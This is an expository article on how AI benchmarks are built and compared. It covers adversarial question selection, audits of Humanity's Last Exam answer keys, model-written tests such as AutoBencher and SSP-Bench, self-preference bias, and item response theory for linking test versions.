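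| Model | SNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 91.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT, trained on all rounds | 90.4% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa, trained on all rounds | 92.6% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet, trained on all rounds | 91.8% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

BERT was bound to score zero on the round 1 test, which contains only questions it had failed. RoBERTa beat BERT by 1.3 points on SNLI and by 47.6 on round 1. After training on all the rounds, RoBERTa beat XLNet on SNLI and on round 1, where the question writers had targeted BERT. XLNet beat RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3, where the writers had targeted RoBERTa. By Wang's rule of thumb, XLNet's 1.8-point lead on round 2 is within the noise, but its 3.9-point lead on round 3 is not.

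### Why progress can stall

Kiela and colleagues hoped that each round would produce a better model as well as a harder test, and they had some evidence for this. After four rounds in which people wrote examples to fool a hate speech detector, the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had reported.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied mathematically how long such improvement can last. In their model of the loop, developers train a classifier whose error rate on the current data is at most ε. Annotators then find every kind of question in the target population that the classifier gets wrong. The next dataset combines the original data with the errors of every classifier so far, in equal parts. At the end, a vote among the classifiers decides each answer.

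Suppose that the original data match the target population and that a perfect classifier exists. If training always found a classifier with no errors on its data, no two models would share an error, and a vote among three would always be right. Real training is imperfect, so take ε = 5%:

- The first model is wrong on at most 5% of questions.
- Its errors make up half of the second dataset. The second model can be wrong on 5% of that dataset, so on at most 10% of the first model's errors. Both are therefore wrong on at most 10% of 5%, or 0.5% of all questions.
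- The original data make up the other half, so the second model could be wrong on up to 10% of all questions.
- The third dataset has three equal parts. The third model can be wrong on at most 15% of each earlier model's errors, which is 0.75% of all questions for the first model and 1.5% for the second.

The vote can be wrong only when at least two models are wrong, which happens on at most 0.5 + 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.75% of questions. In general the limit is 11ε², which is much smaller than ε when ε is small.

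Further rounds need not improve on this by more than a constant factor. To prove it, Shirali and colleagues construct a sequence of models that all fail on the same small group of questions:

- Each model also makes many errors of its own, so the shared group is only 2.5% of the errors that annotators collect from it.
- A new model can fail on the whole group and still stay within its allowance of 5%.
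- After 40 rounds, at least one old set of errors has so little weight in the mixture that a new model can repeat all of them. The loop has in effect forgotten that round.
- No vote can correct the shared errors, because every model makes them.

The shared group makes up ε²/8 of all questions, or about 0.03% here. That is far below the 2.75% guaranteed after three rounds, so the theorems do not rule out further improvement in later rounds. They also show only that a bad sequence can occur. In simulations on images and SNLI, however, the error of the vote levelled off above zero even though a perfect score was possible. The simulations used very small models and no human writers.

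Label noise does more damage. Suppose 10% of questions have random answer keys and ε is 2%. The first model's answers will differ from half of the random keys (5% of all questions), and it will make real errors on at most another 2%. At least 5/7 of its apparent errors, or 71%, therefore come from random keys. If the builders mix these apparent errors half and half with the original data, the share of questions with random keys rises from 10% to at least 41%. A test made only of the apparent errors would be at least 71% noise, unless human checkers removed the bad items.

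Shirali and colleagues also propose a hierarchical design. It runs the three-round loop, combines the three models by vote, and collects the errors of the combined model. A second three-round loop starts from a mixture of the original data and those errors, and a third from a mixture of the original data and the errors of both combined models. A final vote among the three combined models has an error of at most 543ε³. At ε = 1%, this bound is 0.05%, compared with 0.11% for a single three-round loop. At ε = 5%, it is 6.8%, compared with 2.75%, so the extra layer improves the guarantee only when ε is below about 2%. The hierarchical design also takes nine rounds of training instead of three, and the rounds must run one after another.

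### Two equally accurate models

The theory is about whether the loop produces better models. A test also has to compare them, and adversarial selection can make that comparison unfair even when every answer key is right. Suppose models M and N each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, with partly different mistakes:

| | M right | M wrong |
|---|---|---|
| N right | 720 | 80 |
| N wrong | 80 | 120 |

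A builder who keeps only the questions that M fails has a test of 200. M scores 0% and N scores 80/200, or 40%, although both are right 80% of the time on the full set. The sampling bias b is −80 points for M and −40 for N. If the builder had filtered with N instead, the scores would be the other way round. (A model that answers with some randomness would get a few of its old failures right on a second attempt, so its score would not be exactly zero.)

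Even a worse model can overtake N. One that answers only 700 of the 1,000 questions correctly, including half of the 200 that M got wrong, would score 50%. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that this rewards models for being "different without being better". A developer could rise on the leaderboard by avoiding M's training data, so that its model's mistakes fall on questions the test leaves out. They also point out that the filter removes questions on whatever M already does well. If M handles negation perfectly, the test will have no questions on negation and can't show that N fails at it.

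Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with 18 models and four existing tests. They used an algorithm called AFLite to filter each test with each model, then evaluated all 18 models on the results. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, discards the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats.

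Stronger filtering models produced tests that were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, another test with the same three labels as SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%. But the filtering model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Chance explains some of these changes, because a few questions can move a model several places when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%.

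Five people had labelled each question in MNLI and SNLI, and the stronger the filtering model, the less they agreed about the questions that remained. Some of these questions may be difficult, while others are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A ranking based on them therefore depends heavily on the least reliable labels.

Phang and colleagues found similar signs in tests that people had written against a model, but they had only two such collections and drew no firm conclusion. They still consider adversarial tests viable if builders try a wide range of models and don't judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it.

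### Reducing the bias

Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. To avoid depending on one model's mistakes, they suggest writing questions against a group of models with different designs, which Dynabench had begun to do. This spreads the disadvantage more evenly among the models in the group, but it doesn't help a builder compare those models with others outside the group. Kiela and colleagues also concede that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet. Phang and colleagues add that using a group would still favor questions on which people disagree.

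They also suggest testing models on all the earlier rounds and on good static tests, with more weight on recent rounds. They recommend combining adversarial questions with ordinary ones, to cover both the worst case and the average case. They care most about the worst case because a system in a critical role has to cope with it.

Mixing in ordinary questions can remove the bias completely if the builder knows the right proportions. In the example, M answered 80% of the original questions correctly. If the builder keeps a random sample of the questions M answered correctly, instead of discarding them all, N will score about 720/800, or 90%, on that sample. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the original set gives N an accuracy of 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%, and M an accuracy of 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 100% = 80%. The same reweighting corrects a poor mix of topics.

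Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to write valid questions that defeat each system. Each model is then tested on questions aimed at its own weaknesses, so none is disadvantaged by a test built around another model's weaknesses. The writers' success rates in Adversarial NLI are scores of this kind. However, each new model needs fresh writers, and a model could look stronger because its writers were less skilled.

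### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from questions by nearly 1,000 subject experts. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test's leaderboard page, describes how the questions were selected. For a question with a free-form answer to qualify, several leading models had to answer it incorrectly, while a multiple-choice question qualified if the models did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 met this standard and went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who accepted 2,700 for the public test.

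In April 2025 the operators finalized a set of 2,500 questions, after removing known errors and questions that were easy to answer with a web search. To find the searchable questions, they looked for ones that a model answered correctly with a search tool but not without one, and checked them by hand.

At first, every model scored under 10% on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say the low scores were "partially by design". The best score on the leaderboard is now 54.8%, but the rise overstates progress because selecting the questions lowered the scores of the models used as filters. Today's models came later, so the filter affects comparisons between them much less. It could still put a company at a disadvantage if its new models make the same kinds of mistake as its older model in the filter.

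The filter also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail it. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and no model's answer matched them. All 3,500 would pass, and they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The filter would have raised the error rate more than fivefold, and the reviewers would have to find the errors among the hardest questions in the collection.

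### Audits of the answers

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI also offered rewards to outsiders who reported significant errors, but ended the scheme in March 2025.

Later that year FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, used experts and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions against published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers to be wrong or misleading, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. A headline in The Decoder wrongly applied the 29% to the whole test. The organisers then checked questions in these fields themselves and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as wrong. Much of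 the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts had to disagree.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several leading models then attempted it eight times, and another group of experts decided what to do with it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge needed. Many of the 1,143 had faults only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Where the stored answer was at fault, it was usually wrong rather than incomplete or badly formatted.

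One correction concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. The question was how often the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was "not always", because of small numerical differences between computer operations. The new answer is "always", which is right in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer because those differences do occur in practice, so some of the corrections are open to dispute.

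Zhai and colleagues then ran models on the text-only items before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only the items whose question or answer they corrected.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Corrected, before | Corrected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
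| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the corrected questions and 10 on the whole test, which implies that about 26% of the questions were corrected. The faults had therefore lowered every model's score considerably. Correcting them did not change the order of these five models, although it narrowed GPT-5.2's gap to Gemini 3 Pro from 7.1 points to 4.9.

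The corrected questions were also easier than the rest. Based on the same figures, GPT-5.2 got 52.5% of the corrected questions right and about 40% of the others, while Grok got 43% and 24%. This would be expected if many of the faulty questions had passed the original filter only because their keys were wrong. The gap could also arise because the remaining questions include the uncertain ones, which may have faults of their own, or because the experts saw models' answers while they worked and may sometimes have changed a key to match an answer that the models agreed on. All the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so a check by a group with no model on the leaderboard would be valuable.

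As on GSM8K, wrong answer keys also limit how high a score can go. If a quarter of the questions here are faulty, the limit may be little more than 75%. Scale Labs calls this limit the "noise ceiling" and offers HLE-Rolling, a version that the Center for AI Safety keeps revising, for researchers to use when models reach the ceiling. The version of 17 September 2026 includes a year of corrections from internal checks and outside experts, and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a private set.

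The corrections reduce the scoring error c, but the replacements may bring back the original problem. If the operators count a question as easy when current models get it right, they are again selecting questions that particular models get wrong, and any wrong answer keys in the private set are more likely to enter the test. Publishing those questions also uses up part of the private set, which the operators keep to check whether models have overfit to the public one.

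## Having language models write the questions

Test questions written by people are expensive. The problems in GSM1k cost about $150 each. A language model can write a question for a few cents or less, even on subjects where no program can compute the answer. The questions are new, so e, the inflation from exposure, should be small. But the model may write wrong answers, stray from the subject, or produce questions that favor it over other models.

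### Rewriting existing questions

The simplest method is to have one model reword an old question and another check the result. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*. Their first agent could reword the question or the answer options, add background that doesn't help, or add a fifth, wrong option. A second agent compared the new version with the original. If the two versions no longer tested the same knowledge, the first agent tried again.

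Thirty people then reviewed 1,800 of the new questions. They judged 94% equivalent to the originals and found that the stored answer was still right for 97%, so the second agent had missed wrong answers in about 3%.

Most models scored lower on the new questions, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of contamination. But some of the changes make a test harder for any model. A model that knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest scores 70% on average. Adding a fifth option lowers its average score to 68%, whether or not it has memorised anything.

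### Searching for topics that models fail

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, had a model choose the topics as well. In their main experiments, GPT-4 Turbo worked through eight rounds of the same steps:

- It proposed five topics within a subject such as economics, and the system dropped any whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 500,000 views.
- It read the relevant articles and wrote 50 questions and answers on each topic.
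- A weaker model answered the questions without seeing the articles.
- GPT-4 Turbo saw the score for each topic and used it to propose harder ones.

The system then chose the topic with the highest weighted total of three measures: the best model's error rate, the spread of the models' scores, and how badly results on older tests predicted the new ranking. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a few hundred questions on that topic for the final test. Each test cost about $15 to build.

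When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions without the Wikipedia articles, the best models got every one right. When it used the articles, even the best model got 32% of the economics questions wrong, compared with about 6% on the economics parts of MMLU.

This kind of search is better at finding weaknesses than at measuring general ability. Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 among 17 models on existing economics tests, but ranked 16th on Fordism, a topic the search had chosen. This result suggests a gap in Gemini Pro's knowledge of Fordism, but it is weak evidence about the model's ability in economics as a whole, because the system was looking for topics on which models rank differently than usual.

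Reviewers found errors in about 5% of the answers. For factual questions, they checked whether a Wikipedia article supported the stored answer, but this check doesn't rule out other correct answers. One question asks for a byproduct of Henry Ford's wage increases, and the stored answer is that his workers could afford to become customers. The answer that fewer workers quit would also be defensible, but it could be marked wrong.

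### How SSP-Bench builds a test

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, add more checks and choose individual items instead of whole topics. They test four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, answering factual questions without inventing things, answering harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and protecting personal details. (SSP stands for safety, security and privacy.)

For the first three behaviours, the system runs eight rounds of these steps:

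- A writing model proposes narrow topics, using the results of earlier rounds.
- The system gives it material from outside sources. These are mainly Wikipedia for facts and harmless requests, and a database of real incidents involving AI for harmful requests.
- The model writes new items, and the system checks that each one tests the right behaviour, has a label that the source supports, and is of good quality.
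- A steering panel of three small models answers the items that pass. If the panel does too well, the next round aims for harder items, and if it does too badly, for easier ones.

Privacy items come from templates. A program inserts invented names, addresses and other details into medical and legal texts, then adds one of six tasks, such as summarising the text.

An outside source settles some labels better than others. Wikipedia can confirm the year an empire fell. A report of a real fraud shows that a danger exists, but people still have to judge whether a model should refuse a particular request related to it.

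After the last round, a larger panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models answers every item that passed the checks. If a share p of these models gives an acceptable response to an item, then

difficulty = 1 − p

separability = p(1 − p)

The system also scores each item's novelty, or how far its meaning is from the closest item in the old test, and its diversity, or how far it is from the other chosen items. It then picks items one at a time by a weighted total of the scores, with separability given the largest weight, 5. The last column of this example assumes a weight of 1 for difficulty and leaves out novelty and diversity.

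| Models that pass, out of 10 | Difficulty | Separability | Difficulty + 5 × separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The formula therefore favours items that a little under half of the panel passes. Selection cut the safety items from 4,656 to 1,768 and the factual questions from 2,708 to 1,281.

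Separability measures how evenly an item splits the models, but not whether the better models are the ones that pass. An ambiguous item that models answer almost at random also splits them evenly, so selecting for separability can favour ambiguous items, just as adversarial selection favours wrong answer keys.

### Two abilities in one safety score

Deniz and colleagues ran 24 models on the new items. They compared the results with those on aiXamine, a collection of fixed tests that they had helped to build. Some of the scores were:

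| Model | Safety, old | Safety, new | Facts, old | Facts, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 99.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% | 99.3% | 74.9% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.6% | 99.1% | 71.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.6% | 96.9% | 83.9% | 92.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 55.5% | 82.7% | 92.7% |
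| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% | 72.1% | 90.7% |

Kendall's tau between the old and new safety rankings was −0.016, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. But the old safety score averages nine tests of two different abilities. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful requests, as the new test does. The other two use software to look for harmful language in the model's output. When the researchers averaged only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670, meaning that about 84% of model pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

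Mixing abilities in one average can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, one model scores 98% on each of seven refusal tests and 42% on each of two language tests, for an average of 85.6%. Another scores 93% on each refusal test and 98% on each language test, for an average of 94.1%. The second model ranks higher although it refuses fewer harmful requests. If all the models have similar refusal scores, the two language tests can determine most of the ranking.

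The five Qwen 3.5 models caused much of the mismatch. They took the last five places on the old safety score, but all of them were in the top seven on the new test. The published ranks give a tau of about −0.10 for all 24 models (the paper's −0.016 seems to cover only 20 of them) and 0.26 without the Qwen 3.5 models.

These models scored only about 42% on one of the language tests. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to frequent refusals, which leave the software little text to score. But a short refusal contains no harmful language, so it should score well. The cause may instead be the models' visible reasoning. In the privacy tests, Qwen 3.5 models often repeated personal details while reasoning, even when their final answers left them out. If they also repeated harmful requests while reasoning, the software could have flagged that text.

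A comparison with another leaderboard, HELM Safety, is less clear. HELM covers ten of the models, none from Qwen 3.5, and on these ten even aiXamine's mixed score had a tau of 0.467 with the new ranking. HELM's overall average had a tau of 0.600, and its refusal tests alone had 0.511, so separating the refusal tests didn't improve agreement. However, the refusal tests seem to include XSTest, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests and had a tau of −0.511. The HELM results therefore don't settle how often mixed scores mislead, but the aiXamine results show that mixed scores can be badly misleading.

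### Facts, harmless requests and privacy

On factual questions, the top four models ranked in the same order on both tests: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. All four scored between 91.0% and 92.9% on the new test. By Wang's rule of thumb, a gap of less than about 1.5 points is within the noise for 1,281 questions, so the new test alone couldn't establish this order. Its agreement with the old test makes the order more credible. Across all the models, tau was 0.567.

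Tau was 0.649 on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The Qwen 3.5 models responded safely to 98–99% of the harmful requests but answered only 79–84% of the harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so a buyer needs both figures.

The privacy score mixes six tasks, and results differ greatly between them. The table shows how often two models revealed personal details in four of the tasks, and overall:

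| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a text in other words | 93.4% | 56.1% |
| Summarise a text | 86.6% | 54.3% |
| Answer an indirect question about a text | 20.3% | 66.6% |
| Manage a database under a privacy policy | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| All six tasks | 47.5% | 46.1% |

The models are nearly tied overall, but either could win clearly with a different mix of tasks. People could also disagree about whether some of these responses are failures. A doctor who asks a model to reword a patient's record would usually want to keep the patient's name in it. The privacy score therefore combines clear violations of a stated policy with responses that many users would want.

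### Stability and the human check

To see whether a fresh test would give the same ranking, the researchers ran the whole process three times and calculated

stability = (1 + τ) / 2

where τ is the average Kendall's tau between runs. If no models tie, this is the share of model pairs that two runs put in the same order, and random rankings would average 0.5.

| Behaviour | Stability |
|---|---|
| Protecting personal details | 0.978 |
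| Refusing harmful requests | 0.966 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.927 |
| Answering factual questions | 0.868 |

These figures are high, but the privacy runs differed only in the invented details that the program inserted. All the runs also used the same kinds of source and the same selection rules, so any sampling bias from the sources or rules would appear in every run.

Two people also labelled 200 safety items as safe, unsafe or borderline. A borderline request is something a model may discuss in general terms without giving practical help. The annotators agreed on 93.5% of the items, and on 97.5% if borderline and unsafe count as one category. They agreed on 99% of the 200 harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues conclude that at most about 2.5% of the safety labels are wrong.

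This conclusion doesn't follow, because two people can agree with each other and still disagree with the benchmark, which expects models to be cautious on every safety item. The study also reports a kappa of 0.85, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With an observed agreement of 93.5%, chance agreement must be about 57%. If the annotators used each label about as often as one another, their most common label covered at most about 70% of the items. Even if that label was "unsafe", they must have considered roughly 30% of the items borderline or safe. A model that gave a helpful, general answer to one of those items did not necessarily do anything wrong.

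### What the selection costs

As with adversarial selection, the system favoured difficult items for SSP-Bench and left out many that nearly every model handles well. The benchmark's absolute safety rates, such as Llama 3.3 70B's 51.7%, are therefore not estimates of how models behave in ordinary use.

The selection may also have been unfair to some models. The panel included Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the chosen items may target weaknesses that Llama 3.3 70B shares with those models. If so, the effect didn't extend to every family on the panel, because the Qwen 3.5 models did very well even though the panel included older Qwen models.

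The selection had a fairly small benefit over random samples of the same size from the same pool. For safety items, stability was 0.966 with selection and 0.945 with random sampling, and the share of model pairs more than one point apart was 94.2% with selection and 85.2% with random sampling. The differences were even smaller for factual questions. A random sample would thus have ranked the models almost as consistently, and its scores would at least have described the whole pool.

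The choice of steering panel mattered little. When the researchers replaced the three small models with three stronger ones and built a new safety test, the tau between the new and original rankings was 0.928, about the same as between two ordinary runs.

Absolute safety rates also depend on which model judges the responses. In a comparison on 20 models, the main judge rated 75.1% of responses safe on average, and a second judge, LlamaGuard 4, rated 96.0% safe. The two judges ranked the models similarly, with a tau of 0.865. But the main judge's rates in this comparison differ from the paper's main results, and the paper doesn't explain why. Gemma 3 27B has a safety rate of 13.5% in one and 85.5% in the other. This casts doubt on the paper's finding that Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma 3 model, is less safe than the smallest, which scored 93.8%.

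### When a model takes its own test

The SSP-Bench paper doesn't name the model that wrote the questions, so readers can't check whether that model or related models scored unusually well. Other researchers have measured this kind of bias directly.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts in four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text also scored the translations. The table gives each translator's average rank, where lower is better:

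| Translator | Gemini as writer and judge | GPT as writer and judge | Claude as writer and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test. The researchers measure self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the others' tests, so a negative value means that the model favours itself. For Claude, this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a judge may give its own answers high scores simply because they are better, which is why the comparison with the other tests matters.

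Much of the bias came from the judging. When separate software scored the translations, self-bias shrank from −0.55 to −0.09 for Claude and from −0.26 to −0.12 for Gemini, but only from −0.29 to −0.24 for GPT. A model's own writing may still be easier for it to translate. In Aymara and Bemba, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even on different topics. The researchers chose languages like these because the models translate widely used languages too well for bias to show, so the effect may be smaller in an English test.

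### How wrong answers help the writer

A model that writes the answer key can also gain from its own mistakes. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when it writes the key, so 20 stored answers are wrong. When it takes the test, it gets the same 80 right and repeats 12 of its 20 mistakes, which match the key and count as correct, so it scores 92%. Another model is also right 80% of the time but makes unrelated mistakes. It matches the key on 64 of the 80 questions with correct stored answers and on none of the other 20, so it scores 64%. The scoring error c is +12 points for the model that wrote the key and −16 points for the other model.

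In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this was the main source of bias in tests written by seven models. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, then compared this ratio on the model's own test and on a human-written test. On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on the model's own mathematics test and 0.058 higher on its own test of language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60%, a rise of 0.103 would add about 6 percentage points to the model's accuracy.

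To separate the causes, they changed one part of the test at a time:

| What the model supplied | Gain in mathematics | Gain in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The individual gains in mathematics add up to more than the total gain of 0.103, so the effects overlap. The answers still clearly matter most. OpenAI's o3-mini, which checked the model-written answers, marked about 12% of them as wrong. Letting the writers see other models' answers and correct their own reduced this only to about 11%.

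Rewording someone else's questions can cause a similar problem. In *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025), four models reworded questions from MMLU and ARC Challenge. All four then rated how confident they were that the original answer still fitted each new version. As the share of reworded questions grew, the model that had reworded a question was more often confident in the answer when the other three rejected it. Cases in which only the rewording model rejected the answer hardly became more common. This suggests that models sometimes change a question's meaning without noticing.

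Chen and colleagues call this an unfair advantage, but they measured confidence, not test scores, so the size of any advantage is unknown. The other three models could also be wrong. All four models rejected the stored answer more often in subjects where the writer was weak, so the least reliable questions may be in the writer's weakest subjects.

### Evidence of little favouritism

The results from *AutoBencher* suggest that a language model doesn't gain an advantage by writing the questions. Claude 3 Opus came first on questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo itself. GPT-4 Turbo could still have had an advantage, since Claude's lead might have been larger on a neutral test. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions instead, the GPT and Claude families kept the same relative order.

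The source of the answers may explain the difference. The models in *Silencer* wrote the answers themselves, while the model that wrote the questions in *AutoBencher* took factual answers from Wikipedia and computed mathematical ones with a program, so it had fewer chances to put its own mistakes into the answer key.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias mainly by combining questions written by several models. In mathematics, having the models correct one another's answers, reword one another's questions and share lists of topics lowered the average bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining their questions lowered it to 0.022, and giving more weight to the more reliable models lowered it to 0.014. Across all the experiments, the average correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and their scores on tests written by people rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

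Using questions from several models reduces the bias, because each model answers fewer questions that it wrote. The test can still be slightly unfair to models that wrote none of the questions, since they don't have the advantage of answering their own. With seven models writing questions, the remaining bias was less than 0.01, or under 1% of the reference models' average score.

For programming tasks, a system can check more by running the code. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) used agents to find software problems, build tasks from them and run each task in a fresh environment. Each task cost $0.79 and took 36 minutes on average. They note that someone still has to check whether a task is valid, beyond whether its code runs. Many of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified also ran without trouble.

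## Comparing scores when the questions change

Suppose one model scores 70% on a test in spring and another scores 75% in autumn, on new questions. The second model may be better, or the autumn questions may be easier, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Every way of renewing a test creates this problem, and the effect can be large. On SWE-rebench, the same six models scored 13 to 21 points higher on one month's tasks than on the previous month's.

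Test builders have four remedies, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun every model on each version | The old models are still available and behave as before | A full set of runs per version |
| Keep some items in every version | The shared items stay equally hard | The shared items can leak |
| Run a few of the same models on both versions | The change in difficulty affects other models as it affects these | A few extra runs per version |
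| Report scores relative to one reference model | The reference model loses the same share of its score as the others | One extra run |

Rerunning every model removes the need to convert scores, but it is often impossible. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had evaluated when it revised its test in January 2026. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. Some, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the testing software, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

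The second and third remedies are forms of linking, which puts scores from different versions of a test on one scale. Exam boards have done this for decades. Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026), in *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating*, describe the boards' usual methods: giving the versions to groups of equal ability, including the same "anchor" items in each version, or adjusting for other information about the students, such as grades. Boards rarely have the same students sit both versions, because students learn from the first. A language model doesn't remember the first version unless its developer trains it on the questions, so it is more practical to link versions by giving both to the same test-takers when those are models than when they are students.

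The fourth remedy is the relative score that LLMEval-Fair uses. It takes little work, but it fails even in simple cases, as an example below shows.

### Item response theory

Most linking methods come from item response theory (IRT), which gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies its simplest form, the Rasch model, to language models. If a model has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, then

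P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

or, in terms of log-odds,

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θ − b

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% if the item is one unit easier, and 88% if it is two units easier.

Only the difference between θ and b matters, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and analysts often set it at the average ability of the models in the data. If they fit the spring and autumn results separately, the two scales have different zeros.

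Shared items can fix this. Suppose 50 items appear in both versions, and their average difficulty is −0.2 on the spring scale and −0.8 on the autumn scale. The items are the same, so they look easier only because the autumn models are better on average. Adding 0.6 to every autumn ability and difficulty puts both versions on the spring scale.

A richer form of IRT multiplies θ − b by a number a, the item's discrimination, which is high when the item sharply separates strong models from weak ones. The unit of the scale is then arbitrary too, so a link needs both a shift and a multiplier. This form also changes what a score means. *Position*, a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on items with different discrimination.

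IRT works best with many test-takers, but AI tests have few. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical fitting methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item difficulties when there were few models or the models' abilities were clustered.

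### Shared items and how they fail

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues use shared items to add datasets to a collection of benchmarks. They fit an IRT model to the first dataset and choose about 100 representative items as anchors. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate the difficulty of its items while holding the anchors' values fixed, then choose anchors from the new dataset too. A new model answers only the anchors, and the system predicts its score on the remaining items.

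The predictions were within 2 to 3 points of the full scores on average. With 100 anchors per dataset, the rank correlation between the predicted and full rankings was 0.94 on one collection and 0.98 on MMLU. But averaging scores on 100 random questions gave 0.91 and 0.98, so IRT helped mainly when there were fewer anchors. The method also needs many reference models. On the first collection, predictions became reliable only with about 100, although 25 were enough for MMLU.

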